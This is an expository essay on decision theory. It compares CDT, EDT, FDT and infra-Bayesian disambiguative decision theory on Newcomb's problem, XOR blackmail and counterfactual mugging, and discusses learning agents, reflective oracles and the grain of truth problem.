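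The case for an ignorant prior is strongest if the predictor uses a different digit each time. Over 1,000 digits, about half of them even, an agent that always pays gains about $5,000,000 and loses $50,000. An agent whose prior includes every digit never pays and never receives anything. But if the predictor always uses the same odd digit, it never pays anyone, and an agent that always pays only loses money. A prior that sets t at 0.5 must therefore include reasonable probabilities for how the predictor picked the digit.

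The mathematical coin also lets the agent exploit the predictor in a way that an ordinary coin doesn't. Suppose the predictor forecasts the agent's choice by running its program on the message "the digit is odd, please pay". The agent calculates the digit. If the digit is even, the agent knows that the message is false and that it is inside the forecast, so it pays, and the real agent receives $10,000. If the digit is odd, the agent refuses and keeps the $100. To prevent this, the predictor has to work out what the agent would do if the agent had calculated that the digit was odd, which requires a logical counterfactual.

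Paying looks best only if the prior already contains enough mathematics to connect the agent's policy with the predictor's payments. In "agent simulates predictor", the prior must be uncertain about the forecast but treat it as dependent on the agent's program. The early stages of a logical inductor are a natural source for such a prior, because they can capture general patterns while still being uncertain about particular results. A policy chosen at an early stage can still have the agent calculate something later and act on the answer. But an early stage may give a badly wrong ranking of policies. Benson-Tilsen raises this problem for any agent that tries to honour the commitments of its earlier selves, since they were worse at judging policies than it is now.

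Demski describes the choice with a function f(n), the amount of thinking an agent does before it fixes its policy for day n. If f grows slowly, the agent ignores more of what it later calculates, so it can pay in more cases like the mathematical coin, and weaker predictors can predict it. But it also takes longer to get good at choosing policies. Making f grow ever more slowly eventually leaves the agent worse off, and Demski knows of no standard of rationality that determines how slowly f should grow.

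## Can choosing be studied apart from learning?

In the discussion of Finnveden's post, Vanessa Kosoy objects to both academic decision theory and the approach of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), from which FDT emerged. She says theorists in both camps assume that the agent already has a model of the world in some particular form, such as a causal graph, and then ask how it should choose. Kosoy argues that we can't solve the problem of choosing separately from the problem of learning, because a type of model means something only if it comes with an algorithm for learning models of that type.

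On this view, the extra arrows in an FDT graph are suspect until someone explains what experience would teach an agent to draw them. The description of a predictor as "right 99% of the time" is suspect for the same reason. The agent in Newcomb's problem simply knows the predictor's accuracy, while a realistic agent has to learn everything it knows, normally from a sequence of events.

Leong replies that a theorist can use a model that separates choice from learning without believing that they are separate, because the model only has to be a good approximation. Calculus treats space as infinitely divisible, but its formula for the volume of a sphere is useful even if space is not. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it doesn't show that the approximation is good when the environment contains predictors. One way to check is to put a learner into Newcomb's problem.

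### Newcomb's problem every day

Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem every day. It tracks the average payoff of each choice and takes the one with the higher average, except on 10% of days, when it picks at random to keep testing both. The predictor is right about 99% of the agent's choices of each kind, including the random ones. After enough days, the average is close to $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so the agent usually takes one box, without needing a causal graph or a description of the predictor.

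This is a simple case of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) tested basic learning algorithms on a version of Newcomb's problem and on the Prisoner's Dilemma. In both, the algorithms learned to make the choice with the highest expected utility.

Finnveden thinks such a learner usually ends up with EDT's policy, and its averages do estimate the conditional expectations that EDT uses. Kosoy says the learner looks like a follower of CDT. In the learner's model, past actions affect present observations, but nothing affects the actions, which it chooses freely. It takes one box because it has learned to believe that doing so causes the money to be there. This belief is physically false, since the predictor filled the box earlier. So two agents can both apply CDT's rule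 and choose differently, because one learned its causal model from rewards and the other took it from a philosopher's description of the problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) says that followers of CDT and EDT both get the causal structure of Newcomb's problem wrong.

A two-boxer will object that the agent has mistaken a correlation for an effect. The usual way to tell them apart is to act at random, but that doesn't help here because the predictor forecasts the random choices too. If the predictor couldn't forecast them, the agent would learn something different.

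### When the predictor reads the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners in environments that respond to the agent's policy as well as its acts. The policy includes the probabilities with which the agent acts. In one example, a self-driving car chooses each day at random between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same way every day, and careful driving does better in the experiment. But once other drivers know that such cars are always careful, they cut them off more often, so journeys take longer and careful driving loses some of its safety benefit.

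The learners estimate the value of each action in each situation and increasingly favour the action with the highest estimate. In the Newcomb example, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. If the agent takes only the opaque box with probability x, that box is full with probability x, whatever the agent then does. Taking only the opaque box is therefore worth 10x on average, and taking both is worth 10x + 5.

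| Probability of taking one box | Value of one box | Value of both boxes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 9.75 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.25 |

In every row, taking both boxes looks better by 5 than taking one, so the learner takes both more often. This lowers its average reward, but taking both still looks better, so it never switches back. It ends up with 5 per round, when always taking one box would have given it 10.

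A policy is **strongly ratifiable** if every action it ever takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's estimates become accurate and it almost always takes the action with the highest estimate, any policy it settles on is strongly ratifiable. If a policy regularly took a worse action, the estimates would eventually reflect this, and the agent would move away from the policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes.

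The proof requires the agent to keep exploring, so that its estimates are accurate even for actions it rarely takes. A learner that stops exploring has to meet only a weaker condition, that all the actions it still takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, so the learner could keep taking one box without finding out that taking both would have paid more.

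Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, suppose the agent goes to Aleppo with probability a and Death waits there with the same probability. If survival is worth 10 and death is worth 0, going to Aleppo has an expected value of 10(1 − a) and going to Damascus has an expected value of 10a. Only a = 0.5 is ratifiable, and it is also the best policy. But a common type of learner takes the action that currently looks best, except when it occasionally explores, so it can't choose each city with probability 0.5 and its policy can't converge.

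A "softmax" learner does better because it chooses actions with probabilities that rise smoothly with their estimated values, and becomes more decisive over time. Bell and colleagues tested it on a version where an agent that meets Death in Aleppo still gets 5 with certainty. Aleppo is then worth 10 − 5a, which equals 10a when a is 2/3. The learner reliably found this policy if it became decisive slowly enough. But they also constructed a problem with three actions where the only ratifiable policy is to mix equally, and any learner that gets close to it tends to move away again. They prove that a softmax learner almost surely never settles on that policy.

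Their last example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the same probabilities as the agent, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −10. The best policy is to play the same move every time, since the opponent then does too and every round is a draw. But an agent that mostly plays rock learns that paper would win, and switches to it. It then learns that scissors would win, and so on. In the simulations the learners cycled through the moves, and each cycle took longer than the last. Bell and colleagues think the learners never converge here, but they have no proof.

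Kosoy's claim that any reinforcement learner will converge to one-boxing is therefore too strong. It holds if the forecast depends on the act, and Bell and colleagues accept that an ordinary learning problem can represent that case. They think the version where it depends on the policy is more realistic for artificial agents, which can act pseudo-randomly even when others know the probabilities from their code. Kosoy herself says later in the exchange that an agent will converge to two-boxing if the predictor only analyses its source code and ignores its choices. She adds that a perfect predictor requires either a deterministic agent or access to the agent's random bits.

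A learner can still find the best policy if it assigns values to policies instead of actions. It might take one box every day for a month, then both every day for the next month, and compare the average payoffs, 10 and 5. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners of this kind usually converge to the best policy they consider. So the theorist still has to decide whether the agent learns about acts or policies, which is much the same decision that separates CDT and EDT from UDT. This supports Kosoy's view that a model needs a learning method, but it also means that studying learning doesn't let us avoid choosing a setting.

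### Too few encounters, or too far apart

Demski agrees with Kosoy that we shouldn't separate choice from learning. His replies under Finnveden's post are about agents that learn too late, or that have learned what to do but have no incentive to do it.

Suppose a very simple predictor fills the opaque box if the agent took one box last time, and a dollar at the next encounter is worth γ dollars to the agent now. Taking one box costs the agent $1,000 today and is worth γ × $1,000,000, so it takes one box only if γ is above 0.001. An agent that discounts the future by 10% a year will take both boxes if the encounters are 66 or more years apart.

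Demski thinks something has gone wrong with such an agent. It takes both boxes now, but it would like to be an agent that predictably takes one, and it would commit to taking one next time if it could. He compares this to hyperbolic discounting, in which people's preferences between rewards at two dates reverse as the dates approach.

Kosoy answers that an agent caring so little about the future should take both boxes. If it can commit in a way the predictor will see, it can have both boxes today and a full box next time. She adds that agents that start out ignorant need to care about the distant future, because otherwise they have no time to learn. Her answer seems right for the simple predictor, and Demski accepts it for any predictor whose first forecast is fixed or random.

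But he also considers a predictor that studies the agent before their first encounter. A predictable one-boxer now finds a full box on the first day, so discounting no longer explains why the agent should take both boxes. The same difficulty arises if the agent expects never to face another such problem. It has no future rewards to protect, so it takes both boxes, and a predictor that foresees this leaves the opaque box empty.

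Demski adds that a foreseeable last encounter can remove the agent's reason to take one box in many earlier ones. Whether it does depends on the predictor. The simple predictor only copies the agent's previous choice, so the agent does better by taking one box on every day but the last. A predictor that foresees two-boxing on the last day leaves that day's box empty whatever the agent did before. The agent then has no reason to take one box on the second-to-last day either, and the same argument applies to each earlier day, back to the first.

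Kosoy asks how the agent could know that the predictor will be right the first time. It must have learned this, perhaps by meeting many predictors one after another. In that case it will again have learned a model in which taking one box makes the predictor fill the box. Demski suggests instead that the agent learn from smaller problems that it works through in thought, as he also suggested for "agent simulates predictor".

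Neither answer covers an agent that has only read about the predictor. It could have excellent evidence for the 99% figure, for example from records of other people's choices, even if it has never been rewarded for either choice. It could then forecast what it will find in the box, but it would have no experience from which to learn whether to treat that forecast as something it controls.

### Learning to make commitments

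Counterfactual mugging is harder for a learner. If the coin lands tails, the payment depends on what the agent would have done on heads, which nobody observes in that round. Kosoy says that her learner's models leave out this kind of dependence, and that it is unclear how any agent could learn it from observation. Repeated rounds give some evidence, because an agent that pays for a year and then refuses for a year would notice that the $10,000 arrived only in the first year. But it would see almost the same thing if the predictor were just rewarding it for past payments.

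Her solution is to let the agent commit before the toss. The agent can then test the predictor's behaviour, since it averages $4,950 in rounds where it has committed to pay and $0 in rounds where it hasn't.

Demski worries that an agent may permanently harm itself by making foolish commitments before it knows enough. Kosoy answers that commitments should expire after a finite time, and that the agent might be able to choose how long each one lasts. Demski would prefer a rule without an arbitrary limit. He suggests judging commitment schemes by whether they guarantee low regret, meaning that the agent loses little compared with what it could have achieved. Neither has a scheme that provably learns which commitments to make.

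Kosoy also doubts that every sophisticated agent needs to solve counterfactual mugging, because she isn't convinced the problem is fair. An agent that suspects its world contains predictors like the one in the problem could build a successor that can commit.

Kosoy is less confident about cooperation between agents that reason alike. Demski would like an algorithm that, when it plays against itself, reaches outcomes where no player could do better without another doing worse. Kosoy at first saw no reason to expect more than a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. She later moved towards Demski's view, after sketching an argument that mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium of a certain kind in a restricted form of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. But she thinks theorists should probably begin by showing that learners can reach an equilibrium at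 all. For Bayesian learners, this requires an assumption about their initial beliefs.

### Is the truth among the hypotheses?

Most guarantees for Bayesian learners assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. When it isn't, the agent may never settle on one hypothesis. For example, an agent might watch a fair coin but consider only two hypotheses, that it lands heads one-third of the time or two-thirds of the time. Each head doubles the odds in favour of two-thirds, and each tail halves them. If the odds start even, a surplus of ten heads brings them to 1,024 to 1. A fair coin will eventually produce a surplus of ten heads, later a surplus of ten tails, and so on forever, so the agent will keep switching between being more than 99.9% certain of one false hypothesis and being that certain of the other.

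Realizability also matters for UDT. Demski says the case for choosing policies by the prior is strong in realizable situations, where the prior is meaningful. He says the case is less clear in other situations, such as when the agent is uncertain about logic, but he doesn't think this is a reason to give up on updateless reasoning.

An agent can try to make every case realizable by considering every environment that a program could produce, as Marcus Hutter's idealised learning agent AIXI does. AIXI gives each environment a prior weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so simpler environments get more weight. After each observation, it updates the weights by Bayes's rule and chooses the action with the highest expected total future reward under these weights. If the true environment is computable, it has positive weight from the start, and AIXI's estimate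 of how well its own policy will do becomes accurate in the long run.

AIXI gets this guarantee by being more powerful than anything it considers. Each of its hypotheses is a program, and no program can do AIXI's calculation, so none of its hypotheses contains AIXI or another agent like it. AIXI exchanges actions and observations with the world from outside, like a person playing a video game.

Demski and Garrabrant study embedded agents, which are part of the environment they reason about and smaller than it. Such an agent can't store a complete copy of the world in its memory, because the copy would have to include that memory and therefore itself. If the laws of nature are simple, the agent might still write down a short program that generates the whole world. But to get predictions, it would have to run the program, which would compute everything that happens, including the agent's own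 actions. A small part of the world usually can't finish that calculation in time to act on it.

Other agents make the problem circular. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if an embedded agent can reason about its environment, other agents in that environment should be able to reason about it too. What the agent should do depends on what the others will do, which depends on what they expect the agent to do. If two agents each try to predict the other by running its program, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither calculation ends.

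### A grain of truth

Game theorists met this circularity in studying repeated games. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players of a known, infinitely repeated game come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium, provided each gives some positive probability (a "grain of truth") to the strategies the others actually use. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategy in the class they face.

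*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) begins with a small class of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy is to cooperate until round t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. Whatever prior a player has over this class, the best response is also in the class. For example, a player who expects the other to defect in round 10 does best to start defecting in round 9.

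This stops being true if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. After both players have defected, it may be worth cooperating once to find out whether the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, but no strategy in the enlarged class does that. Leike and colleagues say this is typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

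They get around the problem with a **reflective oracle**, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. The question is always whether a program T, given an input x, outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle must say yes if the probability is higher than p and no if it is lower. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random. (It also has some freedom with programs that may never finish.)

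This freedom prevents a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so the answer would be wrong in both cases. But the oracle can answer yes half of the time. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, where the rules allow the oracle to answer randomly.

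An agent with a reflective oracle can use it to choose. Suppose actions α and β have values V(α) and V(β), both between 0 and 1. The agent describes to the oracle a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(α) − V(β) + 1)/2,

and asks whether this is above one half. If α is worth 0.8 and β is worth 0.6, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle says yes and the agent takes α. If the actions are equally good, either answer is fine. The values can depend on other agents that use the same oracle, because the oracle's answers are consistent with all their programs at once.

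A program with access to a reflective oracle can act as a Bayesian agent whose prior covers all programs with access to the same oracle. Leike and colleagues use this to construct a class that contains every computable policy, as well as the best policies for a wide range of priors over the class. An agent's prior can therefore contain a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives nonzero probability to the actual policies of other agents as powerful as itself. No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but one can produce a series of approximations that converges to it, though the program can't compute how close each approximation is.

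### What a grain of truth doesn't guarantee

A grain of truth isn't enough if the agents don't know what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues give the example of matching pennies, in which the first player wins if two pennies show the same side and the second wins if they differ. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two-thirds of the rounds. Either player could win every round against the other's current strategy, the first by always playing heads and the second by playing the opposite of the first player's pattern.

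Each player starts with a prior that if it departs from its routine, it will very probably get nothing forever after. Since the routine gives it some reward, it never takes the risk and never learns that the danger is imaginary. An agent that never takes the $10 because it expects bees has the same problem.

Thompson sampling avoids this. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, acts for a while as though that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. If all the agents do this with a suitable prior over the class, then for any margin ε, the probability that a given agent could gain more than ε by changing its policy goes to zero. The agents still don't learn what would happen in situations that never arise, which is what matters in counterfactual mugging.

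Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) correct and extend this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Leike and Taylor co-wrote both papers. According to the 2025 paper, the 2016 paper concentrated on unknown games and didn't state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem entirely correctly. The 2025 paper proves that Bayesian players of a known repeated game come to play approximately like a Nash equilibrium, even if they don't know that the others are Bayesian.

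This is surprising for matching pennies, because a Bayesian agent always has a best policy that doesn't randomise, while in equilibrium each player chooses heads half the time. The players randomise because their beliefs make heads and tails exactly equally good, and the oracle breaks the tie at random. Dean Foster and Peyton Young had argued that exact ties almost never occur if we perturb the payoffs by small random amounts. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their framework doesn't allow perturbations by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to produce exact ties. The convergence result therefore relies on a freedom of the oracle that has no obvious counterpart in real agents.

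They also apply the oracle to an agent that is uncertain about its own policy. AIXI plans its future actions, whereas Self-AIXI predicts them, as it would predict another agent's. It then takes the action that looks best if its future self behaves as predicted. This requires its own policy to be among those it considers possible, and Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of policies that includes it. They notice that an equation in the original paper on Self-AIXI omits the update on the action the agent has just taken. They think this was probably unintended, since it would make the agent a kind of one-step causal decision theorist instead of an evidential one.

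Both grain of truth papers keep the agent separate from its environment. At each step the players choose independently, given what each has seen, so an agent doesn't treat its present choice as evidence about another player's present choice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes this separation. Its agents consider whole universes, which are programs that produce the agent's actions as well as its observations. It also uses reflective oracles, and aims for a class of universes in which agents can predict themselves and one another consistently. An agent's choice can then be evidence about which universe it is in, and so about what similar agents will do. This can allow cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once.

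Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that all the players share one oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and two agents using different ones could disagree about programs whose behaviour the rules do not determine. They suggest that a shared oracle might be reasonable for members of a common culture, or for parts of a single mind. It is also reasonable for an agent predicting itself, since it can use the same oracle for itself and its environment.

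An oracle removes the circularity, but it doesn't make the agent smaller than its world. An agent that consults one can do calculations that no computer could finish. A computer can approximate the results, but with no estimate of the error. A real embedded agent would therefore still need a way to learn when none of its hypotheses is exactly right. Kosoy proposes using hypotheses that describe only part of the environment, an idea that she and others have developed into infra-Bayesian models.

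## For which classes of problem do the theories agree?

Kosoy introduced partial hypotheses to address a problem about learning, but a theorist can also use them to state CDT, EDT and FDT in the same terms, define classes of decision problem, and prove which theories agree on each class.

### Hypotheses as sets of distributions

Infra-Bayesianism represents a partial hypothesis as a set of probability distributions. The agent that watched a fair coin kept switching between two false hypotheses, but an infra-Bayesian agent could use the single true hypothesis that each toss lands heads with a probability between one-third and two-thirds. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign probabilities to the distributions in the set. It values each policy by its worst expected result across the set, and picks the policy whose worst case is best.

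*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* gives an example with two slot machines. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities may change every round, for reasons the agent doesn't know. An infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst cases, 0.3 and 0.4, so it always plays the second machine. A Bayesian agent needs a prior over the probabilities. A uniform prior also favours the second machine, but some other priors favour the first.

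Worst-case reasoning can make an agent abandon its plans. Suppose one of two envelopes, H and T, holds $10, and the agent has no idea which. A fair coin gives it H on heads and T on tails. On heads, it may swap its envelope for $4. Before the toss, planning to keep H has an expected value of $5 wherever the money is. Planning to swap has an expected value of $2 if the money is in H and $7 if it is in T. The worst case is therefore better for keeping, so the agent plans to keep H. But once the coin has landed heads, the worst case is $0 for keeping and $4 for swapping, so the agent wants to swap.

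The infra-Bayesian update rule prevents this. When an observation rules out a branch, the agent adds that branch's expected value to the hypothesis as a constant. After heads, the hypothesis that the money is in T gets $5 from the tails branch, and the other hypothesis gets nothing. Keeping H is still worth $5 under both hypotheses, while swapping is worth $2 under one and $7 under the other, so the agent keeps H as planned. The agent learns from the observation but still ranks policies as it did beforehand, as in UDT.

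### Contradictions as missing probability

Infra-Bayesian theorists represent predictors by replacing distributions with contributions. A contribution gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1, as a distribution does, but the numbers may add up to less than 1. The difference between their sum and 1 is the probability of a logical contradiction. We can also think of a contribution as a distribution multiplied by a weight. A set of contributions is then a fuzzy set of distributions, to which each distribution belongs to some degree.

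A **supracontribution** is a closed, convex set of contributions that contains the zero contribution and every contribution that is nowhere larger than one of its members. Outcomes have losses between 0 and 1 instead of utilities, and the agent minimises the largest expected loss over the set. Since no loss is negative, including the smaller contributions never changes that maximum.

A **Newcombian problem** is a function ν that takes a policy π and the observations so far, and returns a distribution over the next observation:

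ν(π, o₁ … oₖ) = the distribution of oₖ₊₁.

It comes with a loss for each complete history. Because the whole policy is an input, the agent's observations can depend on what it would do in situations that never arise.

In the infra-Bayesian model of a Newcombian problem, the predictor's forecast of the agent's policy is part of the hidden state, because the agent doesn't see it. At the start, the forecast could be any policy, and the agent has no probabilities for it. As long as the agent acts as the forecast policy would, ν supplies the next observation. If the agent does anything else, the remaining probability on that branch disappears. At the end of the episode, the forecast is again unknown.

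In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, let the loss be 0 for $1,000,000 and 1 for $1,000. If the agent takes one box, the branch where the predictor forecast one-boxing has a loss of 0, and the other branch is contradictory and adds nothing, so the worst-case loss is 0. If the agent takes both boxes, the branch where the predictor forecast one-boxing is contradictory, and the other branch has a loss of 1. The agent therefore takes one box. The $1,001,000 outcome, which a causal theorist has to put back into the algebra, gets no weight.

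The experiment in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* uses an imperfect predictor. The transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. If the agent takes one box with probability p and the predictor has accuracy a, it forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2a − 1) + 1 − a. The agent's expected payoff is then

10 × (p(2a − 1) + 1 − a) + (1 − p),

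which increases with p when a is above 0.55. The simulated agent switched from two-boxing to one-boxing at that accuracy. But the programmers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Its success came from evaluating policies in a model where the forecast depends on the policy.

### XOR blackmail

Newcomb's problem separates CDT from the other theories. XOR blackmail separates EDT from them, and has the same structure as Soares and Fallenstein's case of the share-trading program. ("XOR" is the logician's term for "one or the other but not both".) A house has termites with probability 0.01, and they would cause $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict the owner perfectly. The blackmailer's letter states that exactly one of these claims is true:

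1. There are no termites, and you will pay me $1,000.
2. There are termites, and you will not pay me.

The blackmailer sends the letter if and only if what it says is true. An owner whose policy is to pay therefore gets the letter when there are no termites, and an owner whose policy is to refuse gets it when there are termites.

As in the share-trading case, an owner who follows EDT pays once the letter arrives, because she loses $1,000 given that she pays and $1,000,000 given that she refuses. An owner who follows CDT refuses.

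If we divide the losses by $1,000,000, a policy of paying has an expected loss of

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099,

and a policy of refusing has an expected loss of

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.

Payers lose $10,990 on average and refusers $10,000. Both have termites equally often, but payers also pay $1,000 in 99% of cases.

The infra-Bayesian model has to reach this answer without knowing the forecast, so it considers both forecasts for each policy.

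| Owner's policy | Forecast | Outcomes that survive | Total weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Pay | Letter, no termites (0.99); no letter, termites (0.01) | 1 | 0.01099 |
| Pay | Refuse | No letter, no termites (0.99) | 0.99 | 0 |
| Refuse | Pay | No letter, termites (0.01) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Refuse | Refuse | No letter, no termites (0.99); letter, termites (0.01) | 1 | 0.01 |

In the second row, the letter would arrive with probability 0.01, but the owner would then pay, contrary to the forecast, so that branch disappears. In the third row, the letter would arrive with probability 0.99 and the owner would refuse, so nearly all the weight disappears. The worst case is 0.01099 for paying and 0.01 for refusing, so the agent refuses.

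We leave the third row's total weight below 1. If we rescaled it to 1, as in ordinary conditioning, the row's loss would be 1 and refusing would look terrible.

### When the model gives the right answer

The model's best policy isn't always the best policy for the original problem. A theorem gives a sufficient condition for them to match when the agent faces the problem repeatedly. A policy is optimal if it has the lowest expected loss in the original problem. The condition is that, for some optimal policy π\*, any other policy π is also optimal if everything that could happen to an agent with π is consistent with the agent having π\*.

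If a problem meets this condition, the lowest loss in the model converges to the lowest loss in the original problem as the agent gives more weight to the future. Policies that are optimal for the model in this limit are also optimal for the original problem. The theorem was originally stated for "pseudocausal" problems, but Kosoy now calls the condition "stability" and uses "pseudocausal" for a stricter condition.

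Repetition matters in transparent Newcomb when the predictor predicts what the agent would do on seeing the large box full, and is sometimes wrong. Suppose the predictor still fills the large box with probability 0.1 when the agent would take both boxes. Let the loss run from 0 for $1,001,000 to 1 for nothing, so that $1,000,000 has a loss of about 0.001 and $1,000 a loss of about 0.999.

An agent that always takes both boxes has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0, or about 0.899. An agent that leaves the small box when the large one is full, and takes both when it is empty, does worst when the forecast is that it always takes both. It then finds the large box empty with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 finds it full and contradicts the forecast. Its expected loss is also about 0.899, so the two policies rank equally under the model.

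Over several rounds, a contradiction in any round removes the whole history. The second agent can therefore keep having the wrong forecast only in a branch whose weight keeps shrinking. The table gives the worst-case average loss per round.

| Rounds | Leave the small box when the large one is full | Always take both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| 2 | 0.809 | 0.899 |
| 10 | 0.348 | 0.899 |
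| 100 | 0.035 | 0.899 |

With more rounds, the first column approaches 0.001, which is what this policy really loses.

If the predictor is perfect, repeating the problem doesn't help. When the forecast is that the agent takes both boxes, the agent never sees a full box, so even an agent that would leave the small box never contradicts the forecast. Leaving the small box and taking both therefore have the same worst-case loss, 0.999, however many rounds there are. The problem isn't stable, because everything that happens to an agent that takes both boxes is consistent with the optimal policy.

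### Four theories in one notation

Kosoy presented a more general comparison at the conference *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* in March 2025. She calls the infra-Bayesian rule **disambiguative decision theory** (DDT). In her notation, each complete outcome x has a loss L(x). For each policy π, E(π) is the set of outcomes in which the agent never acts against π, and K(π) is the distribution over outcomes that FDT associates with π.

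An agent that follows FDT minimises Σ K(π)(x) × L(x). An agent that follows DDT minimises

max over π′ of Σ K(π′)(x) × L(x),

where the sum runs only over outcomes x in E(π). This is the calculation in the blackmail table, with π as the owner's policy and π′ as the forecast.

FDT requires a specification of which distribution goes with which policy, and this is where it needs logical counterfactuals. DDT needs only the set of distributions, without labels matching them to policies. If a policy contradicts a distribution, that distribution loses weight, so the agent can often infer the labels. DDT gets its name from the way supposing a policy removes the ambiguity in the agent's beliefs.

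CDT and EDT both need the agent's beliefs about its own policy. CDT also needs a causal account of what would happen if an agent that has one policy followed another. EDT instead needs the problem laid out as a tree of decisions, so that the agent can condition on reaching each one.

Kosoy defines three classes of problem.

- *Formally causal.* For any two policies, every outcome that is consistent with both has the same probability under both.
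- *Pseudocausal.* If every outcome that can occur under π is consistent with π′, then π and π′ lead to the same distribution.
- *Stable.* Some optimal policy π\* meets the condition in the theorem above.

Every formally causal problem is pseudocausal, and every pseudocausal problem is stable. The second part holds because, if everything that can occur under a policy π is consistent with an optimal policy π\*, pseudocausality implies that π and π\* have the same distribution, so π has the same loss and is also optimal. Kosoy writes that stable problems are pseudocausal, but this must be a slip, because she introduces stability as the weaker condition and one of her examples is stable without being pseudocausal.

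### Where they agree

DDT agrees with FDT on every formally causal problem. For each π′, the outcomes that remain in DDT's sum are consistent with both π and π′, so they have the same probabilities as under K(π). The sum therefore can't exceed the loss FDT calculates, and it equals that loss when π′ is π. EDT also agrees with FDT on these problems if they can be laid out as a tree. CDT agrees if, in addition, what would happen under a policy doesn't depend on which policy the agent actually has.

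The absent-minded driver's problem is formally causal, but it has no such tree, because the driver can't tell the junctions apart. EDT doesn't determine what the driver should do without a further rule for dividing probability between the junctions.

For the wider classes, Kosoy proves that DDT and FDT agree on the repeated version of any stable problem if it has enough rounds. Problems closer to being unstable need more rounds.

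The table gives the narrowest class for each problem. For the versions of transparent Newcomb, the advice applies to an agent who sees the large box in the state the predictor asked about.

| Problem | Class | CDT | EDT | FDT | DDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | Formally causal | Both boxes | One box | One box | One box |
| XOR blackmail | Pseudocausal | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pseudocausal | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
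| Transparent Newcomb, empty box | Stable | Both boxes | Undefined | Large box only | Large box only |
| Transparent Newcomb, full box | Not stable | Both boxes | Undefined | Large box only | Indifferent |
| Transparent Newcomb, full box, with errors | Pseudocausal | Both boxes | Both boxes | Large box only | Large box only, if repeated |

Newcomb's problem trivially counts as formally causal, because no outcome is consistent with both one-boxing and two-boxing. CDT still gives a different answer, because on the usual causal account the contents of the box depend on the policy the agent actually has and would stay the same if it acted otherwise. A causal decision theorist would therefore mean something different by "formally causal", and could accept all of Kosoy's results while saying that they put the central disputed case into the easy class by definition.

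XOR blackmail isn't formally causal, because the outcome of termites without a letter is consistent with both policies but has a probability of 0.01 under a policy of paying and 0 under a policy of refusing. CDT still agrees with FDT, because the owner's choice doesn't affect the termites.

In the empty-box version of transparent Newcomb, an agent that would leave the small box on seeing an empty large one always finds the large box full, and takes both. Its observations and actions are also consistent with a policy of taking both boxes on seeing the large one empty. That policy leads to a different distribution, so the problem isn't pseudocausal. But the problem is stable, because an agent following this second, worse policy sees an empty large box and takes both, which is inconsistent with the optimal policy.

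In another of Kosoy's examples, a predictor tosses a coin and shows the agent the result, and the agent presses button A, B or C. C pays $3. A and B pay $4 if the agent would have pressed the same button had the coin landed the other way, and nothing otherwise. FDT recommends always pressing A, or always pressing B, for $4. Followers of CDT and EDT press A only if they are at least 75% confident that they would have pressed it after the other result. If they think they would have been equally likely to press each button, A's expected value is only $1.33, so they press C. They also press C if they expect to press C, which makes their expectation correct. The problem is pseudocausal, so DDT agrees with FDT once there are enough rounds.

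### Constants and pessimism

Adding the same number to every loss can change DDT's advice, but not that of the other three theories. In the version of transparent Newcomb with errors, DDT was indifferent in a single round, with a loss of 0.899 for either policy. If we add 1 to every loss, always taking both boxes has a loss of 1.899, and DDT now recommends leaving the small box when the large one is full. That policy has a worst-case loss of only 0.9 × 1.999, or about 1.799, because DDT doesn't count the extra loss in the contradictory branch either.

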